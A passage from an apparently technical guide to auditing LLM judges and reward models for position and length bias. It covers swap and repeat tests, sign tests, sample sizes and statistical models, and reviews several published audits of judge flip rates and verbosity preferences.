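The quality gap cancels. Close pairs produce more flips than easy pairs, but the ratio of the two kinds is the same for both. With $F$ pairs that go to the first slot twice and $S$ that go to the second slot twice, the estimate is

$$\hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{F}{S}.$$

In the running example, where $F = 60$ and $S = 20$, the estimated pull toward the first slot is half the natural logarithm of 3, or 0.55. Its standard error is $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1/F + 1/S} = 0.13$, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.30 to 0.80. When two answers are equally good, a pull of 0.55 gives the one in the first slot a 63% chance of winning. If the judge would prefer answer X 80% of the time without this pull, X wins 87% of the time from the first slot and 70% from the second.

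Fitting the same model with ordinary logistic regression can give the wrong value for the pull. If the regression includes a separate quality gap for each pair, it estimates each gap from only two verdicts, and adding more pairs doesn't average out the errors. On these counts it would give a pull of 1.10, exactly twice the correct value. Counting only the flips avoids this problem because it doesn't require estimating the gaps.

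In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fit a model with the same kind of position term to judges that compared short factual answers in both orders. They estimate the term at 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.08 for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B and −1.30 for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. With two equally good answers, these judges would pick the first one 59%, 75% and 21% of the time, respectively. According to the paper, the position term can be estimated by swapping the order of the same two answers, but a preference for length can't, because each answer keeps its length when it moves.

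### Checking whether the pull is steady

The formula for $\hat b$ assumes the same pull on every pair, and the repeat test offers a way to check. Take two equally good answers and a pull of 0.55. The first slot wins 63.4% of the time, so a repeat changes the verdict with probability 2 × 0.634 × 0.366 = 46.4%, and a swap changes the winner with probability 0.634² + 0.366² = 53.6%. The flip rate is 1.155 times the repeat rate. The ratio is smaller for pairs with a quality gap, so under the model

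$$\text{flip rate} \leq \frac{e^b + e^{-b}}{2} \times \text{repeat rate}.$$

With a repeat rate of 6%, a pull of 0.55 on every pair could produce a flip rate of at most 6.9%, but the judge's flip rate is 20%. Even at the upper ends of both 95% intervals, a pull of 0.80 and a repeat rate of 8.3%, the limit would be about 11%. The pull must therefore be much stronger on some pairs than on others.

A related check tests whether the position bias also changes direction between pairs. If order never favoured the second slot, X would be at least as likely to win from the first slot as from the second on every pair. The expected share of pairs in which the second slot wins in both orders could then be at most half the repeat rate. That limit is 3%, or 12 pairs, and the audit found 20. This suggests that the second slot has an advantage on some pairs, although chance could explain a difference this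 small.

The estimate of 0.55 is still a useful summary of the judge's overall lean, but it can't predict the verdict on a single pair. Like the net slot preference, an estimate of this kind can be zero even when order matters, so an audit should report it next to the flip rate.

Judges can also react very differently to order when the answers are of equal quality. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* tested judges on pairs of differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements. At temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B picked the same slot in both orders on 58 of 60 pairs. Qwen2.5-14B did so on 32 pairs and picked the same answer twice on 27. Qwen2.5-32B picked the same slot twice on only 5 pairs, but on 21 it chose a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other. Like the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested, all three always declared ties on identical, non-blank answers.

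### The sign test

Before relying on the estimated lean, the team should check that it isn't an accident of the sample. If flips had no overall direction, each would be equally likely to favour the first slot or the second, like the toss of a fair coin. With 80 flips, the expected number for the first slot is 40 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{80}/2 = 4.47$. The observed number is 60, so

$$z = \frac{F - S}{\sqrt{F + S}} = \frac{60 - 20}{\sqrt{80}} \approx 4.5.$$

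A judge with no overall position preference would produce a result this lopsided, in either direction, less than once in 10,000 audits. This calculation is the sign test, which researchers call McNemar's test when they apply it to paired verdicts. It excludes the 320 consistent pairs because they don't show which position the judge favors.

A pilot with 40 pairs and the same proportions would have 6 flips for the first slot and 2 for the second. Eight tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. The interval for the pull would run from about −0.25 to 1.35, so the team couldn't tell which slot the judge favoured.

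The sign test can't detect order sensitivity that has no overall direction. In that case, only the comparison with the repeat rate can show whether order matters.

### How many pairs an audit needs

The usual formula for the number of pairs needed to estimate a flip rate $f$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, f(1-f)}{m^2}.$$

For a flip rate of 10% and a margin of 3 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 pairs, so an audit of 400 pairs is about right for a judge with a flip rate near that level. The judge in the running example has a flip rate of 20%, which varies more from sample to sample, so 400 pairs give a margin of 3.9 points. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take about 683 pairs. Halving any margin takes four times as many pairs.

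These numbers apply to each result that the audit reports separately. If the 400 pairs are divided equally among coding, writing, mathematics and factual questions, each group has 100 pairs, and a 10% flip rate has a margin of 5.9 points. A margin of 3 points in every group would take about 1,540 pairs in total and 3,080 verdicts, before any repeats. The extra pairs can be worthwhile because a judge's preference for one slot can depend on the task. Shi and colleagues measure preference fairness on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench but 0.22 on the software-development benchmark DevBench, which indicates a preference for the second slot.

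The precision of the estimated pull depends on the number of flips, not directly on the number of pairs. The interval of 0.30 to 0.80 is based on 80 flips. A judge that flipped half as often, with the same three-to-one split, would need 800 pairs to get 80 flips and an interval of the same width. A very consistent judge may never produce enough flips for a precise estimate, but in that case order affects few of its labels.

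Repeating each query ten times would give the team 8,000 verdicts but still only 400 independent pairs, so repeats are not a substitute for more pairs. For this reason, *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* treats the task as the unit of sampling and never counts repeated or reversed calls as independent samples. Pairs that come from the same prompt may not be independent either, so a team that resamples its data to calculate an interval should resample whole prompts, with all their pairs, orders and repeats.

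### Why stable verdicts can still be biased

Repeating a query in the same order measures random variation but not position bias, because any effect of the order is repeated too. A judge that always chose the first slot would give the same verdict on every repeat and reverse it on every swap. Shi and colleagues found a less extreme case in Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had a repetition stability of 1.00 on MT-Bench but changed its verdict on 33% of pairs when the responses were swapped. *Reliability without Validity* reports that Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a net slot preference of 19 points.

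Taking a majority vote over repeats in one order doesn't remove position bias, and can strengthen it. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the one shown first wins 63% of the time. A majority vote over 11 independent verdicts in the same order would pick that answer about 82% of the time. The vote makes the label more reproducible by reducing the random variation that sometimes let the second answer win.

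Comparing how often repeated verdicts disagree in each order doesn't test for position bias either. In a pilot with 80 prompts, Ayyagari had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare answers from a stronger and a weaker Gemini model, then reversed their positions. The disagreement rates were 2.86% and 2.89%, and the same model won overall in both orders. Ayyagari concludes that this rules out position bias for this pair of models. However, a judge that always chose the first slot would also have equal disagreement rates, 0% in each order. The unchanged overall winner does rule out a judge that extreme, but a clearly better model would still win in both orders if reversing the positions flipped a fifth of the verdicts. Ayyagari acknowledges that the gap between the two models could have hidden a position effect that would appear on closer pairs. Comparing the verdicts on each prompt across the two orders would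 have measured the position effect.

### Repeated trials with a random order

*The Coin Flip Judge?* used an unusually large number of repeats, collecting 50 verdicts per question at temperature 1 from each of two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each of the 29 questions had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the judge's most common verdict on the question. In a smaller run of ten trials at temperature 0, the figures fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The rates at temperature 1 varied widely between questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, but on another eight more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the majority.

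These figures don't isolate random variation, because the study randomised the order of the answers between trials. A judge that always chose the first slot would pick each answer in about half of the trials. If the study recorded which answer won, that judge would have a flip rate near 50% without any randomness in its verdicts. A true repeat test would keep the answers in the same order.

The study also reports position bias. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, response A won the majority of trials on 21 of 29 questions. If neither response had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.024 by a sign test. But the paper describes A as the answer presented first, and also says that A was GPT-4o-mini's answer and that the order was random.

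If A means GPT-4o-mini's answer, the 21 majorities show that the judge preferred that model's answers, either for their quality or because that model wrote them. If A was always shown first, the result mixes the effects of position and model. The majorities would measure position bias only if A means the first slot, whichever answer was in it. That reading is hard to reconcile with the other results, because a question with a clear winner would then split about evenly between A and B. Both judges had flip rates below 5% on the knowledge questions, where the paper assumes the winners are clear.

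The 21 majorities therefore don't come from matched swapped pairs and are weak evidence of bias towards the first slot. The paper acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini's preference for its own answers could partly explain them. Separating the 50 trials by order and comparing the results for each question would show how much of the preference depends on the slot rather than the answer.

### Estimating order effects apart from human agreement

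A judge with no position bias can still disagree with people about which answers are better. DIAL, a statistical method from Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), uses different data for each problem. It estimates order effects from many comparisons by LLM judges, and needs a small number of human comparisons only to bring the resulting scores closer to human preferences.

For each judge $k$, the method gives every item $i$ a score $s_{ki}$ and the judge a single pull $b_k$. In the experiments on real data, the items are the language models whose answers the judges compare. The probability $p$ that item $i$ beats item $j$ follows

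$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = s_{ki} - s_{kj} \pm b_k,$$

with a plus sign when $i$ is shown first and a minus sign when $j$ is. This is the noisy model from above, except that the quality gap is now a difference between two scores that recur in many comparisons.

Because the scores recur, the method can estimate the pull even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge compares X with Y, Y with Z and X with Z, always with the first-named item in the first slot. Adding the log-odds of the first two comparisons and subtracting those of the third gives

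$$(s_X - s_Y + b) + (s_Y - s_Z + b) - (s_X - s_Z + b) = b.$$

This method assumes that each item has one score that applies in every comparison. A swapped pair doesn't need that assumption, so it is the safer design for an audit. If the comparisons form no suitable loop, the method can't separate position bias from the items' scores.

After estimating the pull, DIAL removes it and uses $\sigma(s_{ki} - s_{kj})$ as the judge's preference. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders also treats the slots equally, but it makes the preference look weaker than it is. Suppose the judge would prefer X 80% of the time without any pull. With a pull of 2, X wins 97% of the time from the first slot and 35% from the second, and the average is 66%. With a pull of 0.55, the average is 79%, so the difference is small.

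DIAL handles the human data in a separate part of the model. Its simplest version finds the pattern of scores that the LLM judges share and assumes that human scores follow the same pattern, up to a scaling factor. Estimating that factor takes only a few human comparisons, far fewer than estimating every item's human score from scratch. If the shared pattern fits the human data poorly, an adaptive version gives the human comparisons more weight and lets them change the pattern.

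An audit of position bias should use the version that fits the LLM data first. Cai and colleagues warn that in the adaptive version, human comparisons can bias the estimates for the LLM judges when the assumed link between human and LLM judgments is only approximately right. A judge's measured position bias could then depend partly on how people rated the answers, even though position bias is a property of the judge alone.

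Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 LLM judges, with every comparison shown in both orders. They then tested DIAL on five order-sensitive judges, discarding swapped verdicts until only 5% of the displays were in the reverse order. A method that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, and worse again when the researchers added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. The versions of DIAL with a position term remained stable. This is good evidence that a small share of swaps can protect a ranking of models from position bias, but weaker evidence about individual training labels. DIAL assumes a single position bias for each judge, and the repeat test in the running example shows how badly that assumption can fail.

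## How much position bias audits have found in LLM judges

Two 2023 studies, by Zheng and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, showed that the order of the answers could decide a large share of verdicts. Shi and colleagues then extended the evidence to 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. When the answers are swapped, judges released since then often change fewer of their verdicts on MT-Bench than GPT-4 (18%) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (33%) did, but some change their verdicts on a third or more of the pairs in other tests.

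### An audit of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* covers 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 verdicts collected in March and April 2026. It gives flip rates for 17 of the judges on two benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons of chat answers, in which the judge could declare a tie. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs of answers from mathematics, coding, writing and analysis, labeled by which one is objectively correct.

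All judges ran at temperature 0. To keep them comparable, the researchers switched off built-in reasoning in most of the models that have it and capped it at 128 tokens in two Gemini Pro models. The results therefore don't show how these models judge when they can reason at length.

The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. The rate was higher on JudgeBench for 13 of the 17 judges. It rose from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini. It fell from 3.8% to 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.5% to 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

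The threshold model offers an explanation based on the quality gap that the judge perceives. This gap is large when the judge can solve a hard problem and small when it can't tell which answer is right, and a small gap gives the order more influence on its choice. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the correctness labels on about 96% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with about two thirds for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini.

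### Net preferences that don't fit the flip rates

*Reliability without Validity* also reports the size, but not the direction, of the net slot preference on MT-Bench for all 21 judges. The figures range from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Many conflict with the reported flip rates. In a test without ties, the flip rate must be at least twice the net preference. For example, Llama 3.3 70B has a net preference of 5.7 points, so it should flip on at least 11.4% of pairs, but its reported rate is 7.7%.

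Nine of the 17 judges with both figures break this bound. For four of them, the net preference is even larger than the flip rate:

| Judge | Net slot preference | Lowest flip rate possible without ties | Reported flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points | 38.4% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points | 25.0% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 points | 18.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points | 7.6% | 3.5% |

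Ties are one possible cause, because the paper measures bias as the distance between 50% and the first slot's share of verdicts, and ties distort that share if they stay in the total. With 20% ties, a judge with no slot preference would get a bias of 10 percentage points, and a judge that picks the first slot 50% of the time and the second slot 30% would get zero.

The column may instead hold the difference between an answer's win rates in the two orders, which is twice the net preference. The flip rate then only has to be at least as large as the reported figure, and no judge falls short of that figure by more than 0.6 points. The researchers ran the bias audit and the consistency test separately, which could explain differences that small but not a factor of two. Both explanations are inferences from the published tables, and choosing between them would require the raw verdicts.

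For now, the flip rates are safer to rely on than the net preferences. Kimi K2.5 has a net preference of only 0.4 points but flips on 9.5% of MT-Bench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest net preference in the audit, 0.2 points, but that figure is hard to interpret without a published flip rate for the model.

### High repeatability with strong bias

The same audit tested whether judges that repeat their verdicts are insensitive to order. The researchers asked for each verdict three to five times, with caching off, and measured agreement between runs on a scale where 1 is perfect. Qwen 3 8B scored highest on MT-Bench (0.992), followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988). Both also showed position bias. The paper calls this combination a "consistency-bias paradox", defined as an agreement score above 0.95 and a net preference above 10 points.

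Because of the problem with the net preferences, that definition may not fit either judge. Without ties, a flip rate of 18.9% allows a net preference of at most 9.5 points. But the underlying finding doesn't depend on the definition. Qwen 3 8B almost never changed its verdict when the researchers repeated a query, but swapping the answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs.

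MiniMax M2.7 has almost the same flip rate on MT-Bench as Qwen, at 18.1%. In the audit, single runs matched the majority verdict 99.5% of the time for Qwen and 94.3% for MiniMax. At those rates, two runs in the same order would give different verdicts on about 1% of pairs for Qwen and 11% for MiniMax. Subtracting these percentages from the flip rates leaves an order effect of about 18 points for Qwen and 7 for MiniMax. Judges with nearly equal flip rates can therefore need different remedies, since averaging repeated verdicts would help MiniMax much more than Qwen.

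### Do stronger judges flip less?

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges of different strength on LLMBar, an adversarial benchmark of 419 answer pairs. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, flipped its verdict on 32.0% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model flipped on 11.7% to 14.7%. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to flip less often, with a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate.

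Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because every flipped pair contains one wrong verdict. A judge that is right 90% of the time over both orders can flip on at most 20% of pairs, and the limit is higher for less accurate judges. The eight judges also come from only two model families, so the correlation may largely reflect a difference between Qwen and MiniMax.

Newer releases weren't necessarily less biased. The newest MiniMax model tested, M2.7, had the highest rate in its family, 14.7%. Yang and colleagues also found no statistically significant gain in accuracy from one MiniMax release to the next.

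### Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries

Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the largest bias in these recent audits, although its MT-Bench results were unremarkable. In *Reliability without Validity*, it flipped on 12.3% of MT-Bench pairs and had a net preference of 4.1 points. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had it and two other judges compare summaries of news articles from SummEval, a dataset with human quality ratings. They queried each judge in both orders at temperature 0.

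| Judge | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |

In the main experiments, which used 1,000 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its winner on 79.5% of pairs when the order changed. All but one of these flips favored the second slot, a net preference of about 40 points. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 30.0% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 10.6%.

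The two Haiku results may differ for several reasons. The task was different, and two summaries of the same article may be closer in quality than two answers to a chat question. The prompt required a single-letter answer, so the model could not write a comparison before its verdict. It also labelled the second summary "Assistant B" in both orders, so the model may have favored the label rather than the position. None of these conditions is sufficient alone to explain the difference, because the other two judges got the same summaries and prompt and flipped far less often.

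BayesJudge is a statistical model that combines verdicts from people and LLM judges. For each pair of answers, it estimates the probability that each answer is better and the probability of a tie. At the same time, it estimates how each person tends to err and how strongly each judge favors an answer because of its position. It needs verdicts with the answers in both orders to separate a judge's position bias from the quality of the answers.

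Its estimates give the right direction but may be off in size. In a simulation, the researchers gave one judge a position coefficient of 2.0, and the model's estimate settled at 1.40. On the real data, the flip counts provide a check. BayesJudge adds its coefficient to one answer's score and subtracts it from the other's, so the coefficient is half the slot pull defined in the previous section. For GPT-4o-mini, doubling the estimate of −0.57 gives a pull of −1.14, and the formula based on flip counts gives

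$$\hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{27}{273} = -1.16.$$

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the two methods give −4.70 and −3.34. The data show a very strong pull, but its size can't be estimated precisely because only one flip was towards the first slot.

### Close comparisons of research proposals

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on a much harder task. They took descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and used a language model to insert one methodological flaw into each. The judge saw the original and the flawed version and had to choose the sounder design. The benchmark has 1,858 pairs. The median description was about 1,050 words, and the edit changed only 2% of the text.

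The researchers report each model's consistent accuracy (the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders) and its average accuracy over the two orders. Claude Opus 4.6 had a consistent accuracy of 43% and an average accuracy of about 66%. The researchers also count the pairs each model judged correctly in only one order, which are the flipped pairs because the judges couldn't declare ties. Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on 871 of 1,858 pairs, or 47%. Claude Opus 4.7 flipped on 23%, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each flipped on 14%. The strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, had a consistent accuracy of 78% to 79% and an average accuracy of 86% to 88%, which implies that they flipped on roughly one pair in six.

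These rates are higher than the same models would have on an unselected sample, because the researchers removed pairs that a group of models had solved in both orders and kept pairs with flipped verdicts. Some pairs may also lack a clearly better answer, since an estimated 86% of the items are valid, based on a review by people with graduate training in machine learning.

When a model was right in only one order, the original design was often first, which indicates a bias towards the first position. Ebadian and colleagues checked whether these correct verdicts were lucky guesses by having another model read the reasoning behind 8,781 of them. In 85.5% of cases, the reasoning identified the inserted flaw and correctly explained why it mattered. In almost all the others, it identified the right part of the design but gave a different reason. So the judges had usually identified the flaw in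 one order but chosen the flawed design in the other. In one example, a model criticized a proposal for excluding failed cases from a win rate, but praised the same exclusion when the order was reversed.

This result complicates the threshold model, which assumes that position adds a fixed pull toward one slot and that order doesn't change the judge's view of the two answers. Here, the order seems to have changed how the judge assessed the answers. Ebadian and colleagues suggest that reading the flawed version first affects how the judge then assesses the original, but they say they have no clear explanation.

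Order also affected models' stated confidence and the length of their reasoning when their verdicts didn't flip. The researchers measured this by comparing the two orders on pairs that a model got right both times. When the original came second, several models were less confident and reasoned for longer. The pattern was strongest in the Claude Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5 and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's stated confidence was uninformative because it was high on every item. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the lower confidence, because several models also reasoned for longer on pairs where their confidence stayed the same.

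A swap test counts all these pairs as consistent, which is enough if the team uses only the winner as a label. If the team also weights the labels by the judge's confidence, the order of the responses can still influence training through these pairs.

### Order effects without a second answer

Scoring each answer separately removes the order effect, but when Ebadian and colleagues had models rate each proposal on its own from 0 to 100, every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate than in pairwise comparison. Claude Opus 5 remained the most accurate, at 68.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least accuracy, which is consistent with it having the most to gain from removing the order effect.

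Scoring responses separately also does not rule out the effect that Fein and colleagues found in scalar reward models, where the reward depends on the order of material inside the scored text. To test for this effect, a team has to rearrange the options within the text and score it again. The finding matters most for training data that contains lists of options.

### Prompt text that favors a slot

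In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) studied LLM judges on code generation, program repair and test generation. Each pair had one good and one bad piece of code. The researchers left the code unchanged and added a short note about each answer to the judging prompt. One note said that 90% of developers had preferred the style of Assistant A, whose answer came first. Others described that answer as a refined version, as the work of a well-known model, or as having rich formatting and engaging trivia.

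Several of these notes moved verdicts towards the answer they favored. Accuracy rose when that answer was correct and fell, often sharply, when it wasn't. The judges were two small open Qwen models and a GPT-based model. The note about formatting and trivia changed the GPT-based judge's accuracy the most, reducing it from 77.5% to 62.5% on test generation.

This shows how a badly built prompt can produce a position effect. It isn't evidence that neutral rewording changes a judge's slot preference, because the notes make claims about one of the answers. If a note stays with the first slot when the answers are swapped, its influence adds to the slot pull $b$, and a swap test detects the combined effect. The swap test misses the influence of a note that moves with its answer, because that influence becomes part of the perceived quality gap $d$. A team should therefore remove model names, vote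 counts and similar information from the prompt before running the test.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the Qwen model specialized for code gave a readable verdict on about 99% of inputs, but the general-purpose one did so on only about 44%. A flip rate for the general-purpose model would therefore cover fewer than half of the inputs.

### The same judges in different audits

Several judges appear in more than one audit, so it is possible to compare their flip rates on different tasks.

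| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | SummEval | *Tampered ML* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | – | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% | – | 29.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 79.5% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | – | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | – | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 30.0% | – |

The columns differ in method as well as task. The MT-Bench and JudgeBench figures count any change of verdict, and those models used little or no built-in reasoning. The SummEval figures count only changes of winner. In *Tampered ML*, the models had reasoning switched on, mostly at high settings, and had to pick a winner. Reasoning didn't eliminate the order effect there, but the table can't show whether reasoning reduced it, because the pairs were also much closer.

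Comparisons within a column are more reliable, since the judges saw the same pairs and similar prompts. They show that flip rates differ widely between judges. On *Tampered ML*, Claude Opus 4.6 flipped more than three times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the ranking of judges changes between tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the second-lowest flip rate of 17 judges on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, and the highest of the 19 models with published counts on *Tampered ML*.

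A judge's preference for a position can also depend on the task, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or on the assistants' names, as with the early Claude model that Zheng and colleagues tested.

A published flip rate therefore applies only to a judge with a particular task, set of pairs and prompt. A team choosing Claude Opus 4.6 as its judge could find rates of 2% and 47% for the same model, or about 9 flips and 188 in 400 pairs. The team can learn which figure is closer to its own flip rate only by auditing the judge on its own pairs with its own prompt.

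## Measuring length bias

A judge that always picks the longer answer passes both the swap test and the repeat test. To measure length bias, the team has to compare the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better with its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better, or rewrite the answers to change their lengths.

### Correlating length with the verdict

The simplest measure of length bias is the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict. For each comparison, the difference is the first answer's length minus the second's, and the verdict is coded as +1 if the first answer wins and −1 if the second does. *Reliability without Validity* used this method for its 21 judges. For a scalar reward model, the team can correlate each answer's length with its score.

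Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had a small open model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt. It tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in word count was large. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't establish a length bias, because the longer answers may have been better. The pattern also varied between prompts, so a single number for the effect of length will describe some prompts better than others.

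For reward models, the correlation between length and reward can have the opposite sign from the effect found in a controlled test. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of good and bad answers to varied prompts. The rank correlation was positive for all five of their models, ranging from 0.27 to 0.61, yet four of the five gave lower scores to long correct answers in mathematics. The correlation can't show whether these models favour length on some tasks and penalise it on others, or whether the longer answers in RewardBench 2 are better.

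Pooling answers to different prompts can also distort the correlation between length and score. A request for an essay gets longer answers than a request for a date, and those answers may score higher for reasons unrelated to length. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt is more relevant. When Fein and colleagues scored 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts, the average size of the within-prompt correlation was 0.10. The average size was 0.40 when all answers on RewardBench 2 were pooled, although the difference in datasets may explain part of the gap.

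### Adding an independent quality label

A regression can separate the two influences if the team knows which answer in each pair is better. Let $p$ be the probability that the first answer wins. The noisy model of the slot pull extends to

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma q + \lambda \ell,$$

where $b$ is the slot pull. The quality label $q$ is +1 if the first answer is better and −1 if the second is, and $\ell$ is +1 if the first answer is longer and −1 if the second is. The coefficient $\lambda$ is the length pull, in the same log-odds units as $b$. If some pairs differ much more in length than others, the logarithm of the length ratio is a better choice for $\ell$.

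Suppose two judges with no position bias compare the same 1,000 pairs of answers. The longer answer is better in 600 pairs and the shorter answer in 400.

| | Right when the longer answer is better | Right when the shorter answer is better | Verdicts for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without length bias | 80% | 80% | 56% |
| Judge with length bias | 90% | 60% | 70% |

The first judge picks the longer answer in 480 + 80 = 560 pairs, slightly more often than the shorter one, but it has no length bias. In this model, the length pull is the average of the log-odds that the longer answer wins when it is better and the log-odds that it wins when it is worse. For the first judge, these are 1.39 and −1.39, so the length pull is zero. For the second judge, they are 2.20 and −0.41, so the length pull is 0.90.

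The labels must come from a source other than the judge. If 20% of them were wrong at random, the unbiased judge would appear to be right 71% of the time when the longer answer is better and 64% when the shorter one is. The regression would then give a length pull of 0.18, even though the judge has none. Errors of this size are realistic, since InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, the rate expected if each were wrong at random on about 16% of pairs. If the people who supply the labels favour longer answers themselves, $\lambda$ measures only how much the judge's preference for length differs from theirs.

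The best-known regression of this kind is length-controlled AlpacaEval, a 2024 revision of a leaderboard on which an LLM judge compares each chat model's answers with a baseline model's. The regression includes terms for the models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. It then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. This works for a leaderboard because the model terms capture much of the difference in quality. In training data where one model wrote both answers, those terms cancel, so an audit needs a quality label for each pair.

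### Accuracy when the better answer is shorter or longer

The team can instead use the same labels to compare the judge's accuracy on the two kinds of pair. In the example, the difference is zero for the first judge and 30 points for the second.

Saito and colleagues measured length bias with HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between pairs of conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they preferred the longer conversation, but much less often when they preferred the shorter one. The bias score, which is based on this gap, was 0.33 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for GPT-3.5. The researchers used human preferences as the standard because they wanted the judge to replace human annotators, so they didn't need to know whether the longer conversations were really better.

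The answers in the mathematics experiment by Fein and colleagues are either correct or incorrect, so the experiment doesn't depend on human preferences. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 points |
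| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 points |

The concise correct answers had about as many words as the incorrect ones (171 and 184 on average), so the first column is close to an equal-length baseline. DeBERTa, the oldest model, did no better than chance on that baseline. Its accuracy rose to 83.7% when the correct answer was longer, but it would probably have favoured a padded wrong answer too. Among the four newer models, AllenAI-Llama-8B lost the most accuracy, falling from four problems right out of five to only slightly better than chance.

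The long answers differed from the concise ones in more than length. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the long answers by expanding correct solutions to two or three times their length. It may have written clumsy prose or made mistakes in the extra steps, and those flaws could also have affected the reward models' scores.

### Padding an answer

Padding lengthens an answer without adding information. Zheng and colleagues padded lists by repeating their items, then checked whether the judge preferred the padded version. According to Saito and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred it more than 90% of the time in this test, and GPT-4 less than 10%.

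Yang and colleagues added a fixed string of harmless filler text to answers from LLMBar. They report a "verbosity bias" of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models but don't define the measure. It is most likely the share of verdicts that changed after they padded an answer.

The team should count changes towards the padded answer separately from changes away from it, because the overall share of changed verdicts doesn't show whether the judge favours padding. Filler can't improve an answer, so a change towards the padded answer is an error, but a change away from it may be justified. Some verdicts change at random, so the team should also compare both counts with the results of a repeat test. A padding test covers only crude padding. A judge that detects repeated list items may still favour a fluent answer that takes three paragraphs to say what another says in one.

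### Rewriting an answer twice

An LLM can produce more natural changes in length, but it tends to change other things too. When asked only to lengthen an answer, it may also correct the spelling and tidy the formatting. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) removes the effect of such side changes, on average, by rewriting each answer twice.

The method estimates how much an attribute, such as length, changes a reward model's score. Let $y$ be a short answer to prompt $x$, let $y^{+}$ be the version an LLM writes when asked to lengthen it, and let $y^{+-}$ be the version it writes when asked to shorten $y^{+}$ again. The single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates are

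$$\hat\tau_{\text{single}} = R(x,y^{+}) - R(x,y), \qquad \hat\tau_{\text{double}} = R(x,y^{+}) - R(x,y^{+-}).$$

If an answer is already long, the LLM shortens it and then lengthens the shortened version. The auditor averages the estimates over all answers. A third, "naive" estimate uses no rewrites. It is the average score of the long answers in a dataset minus the average score of the short ones.

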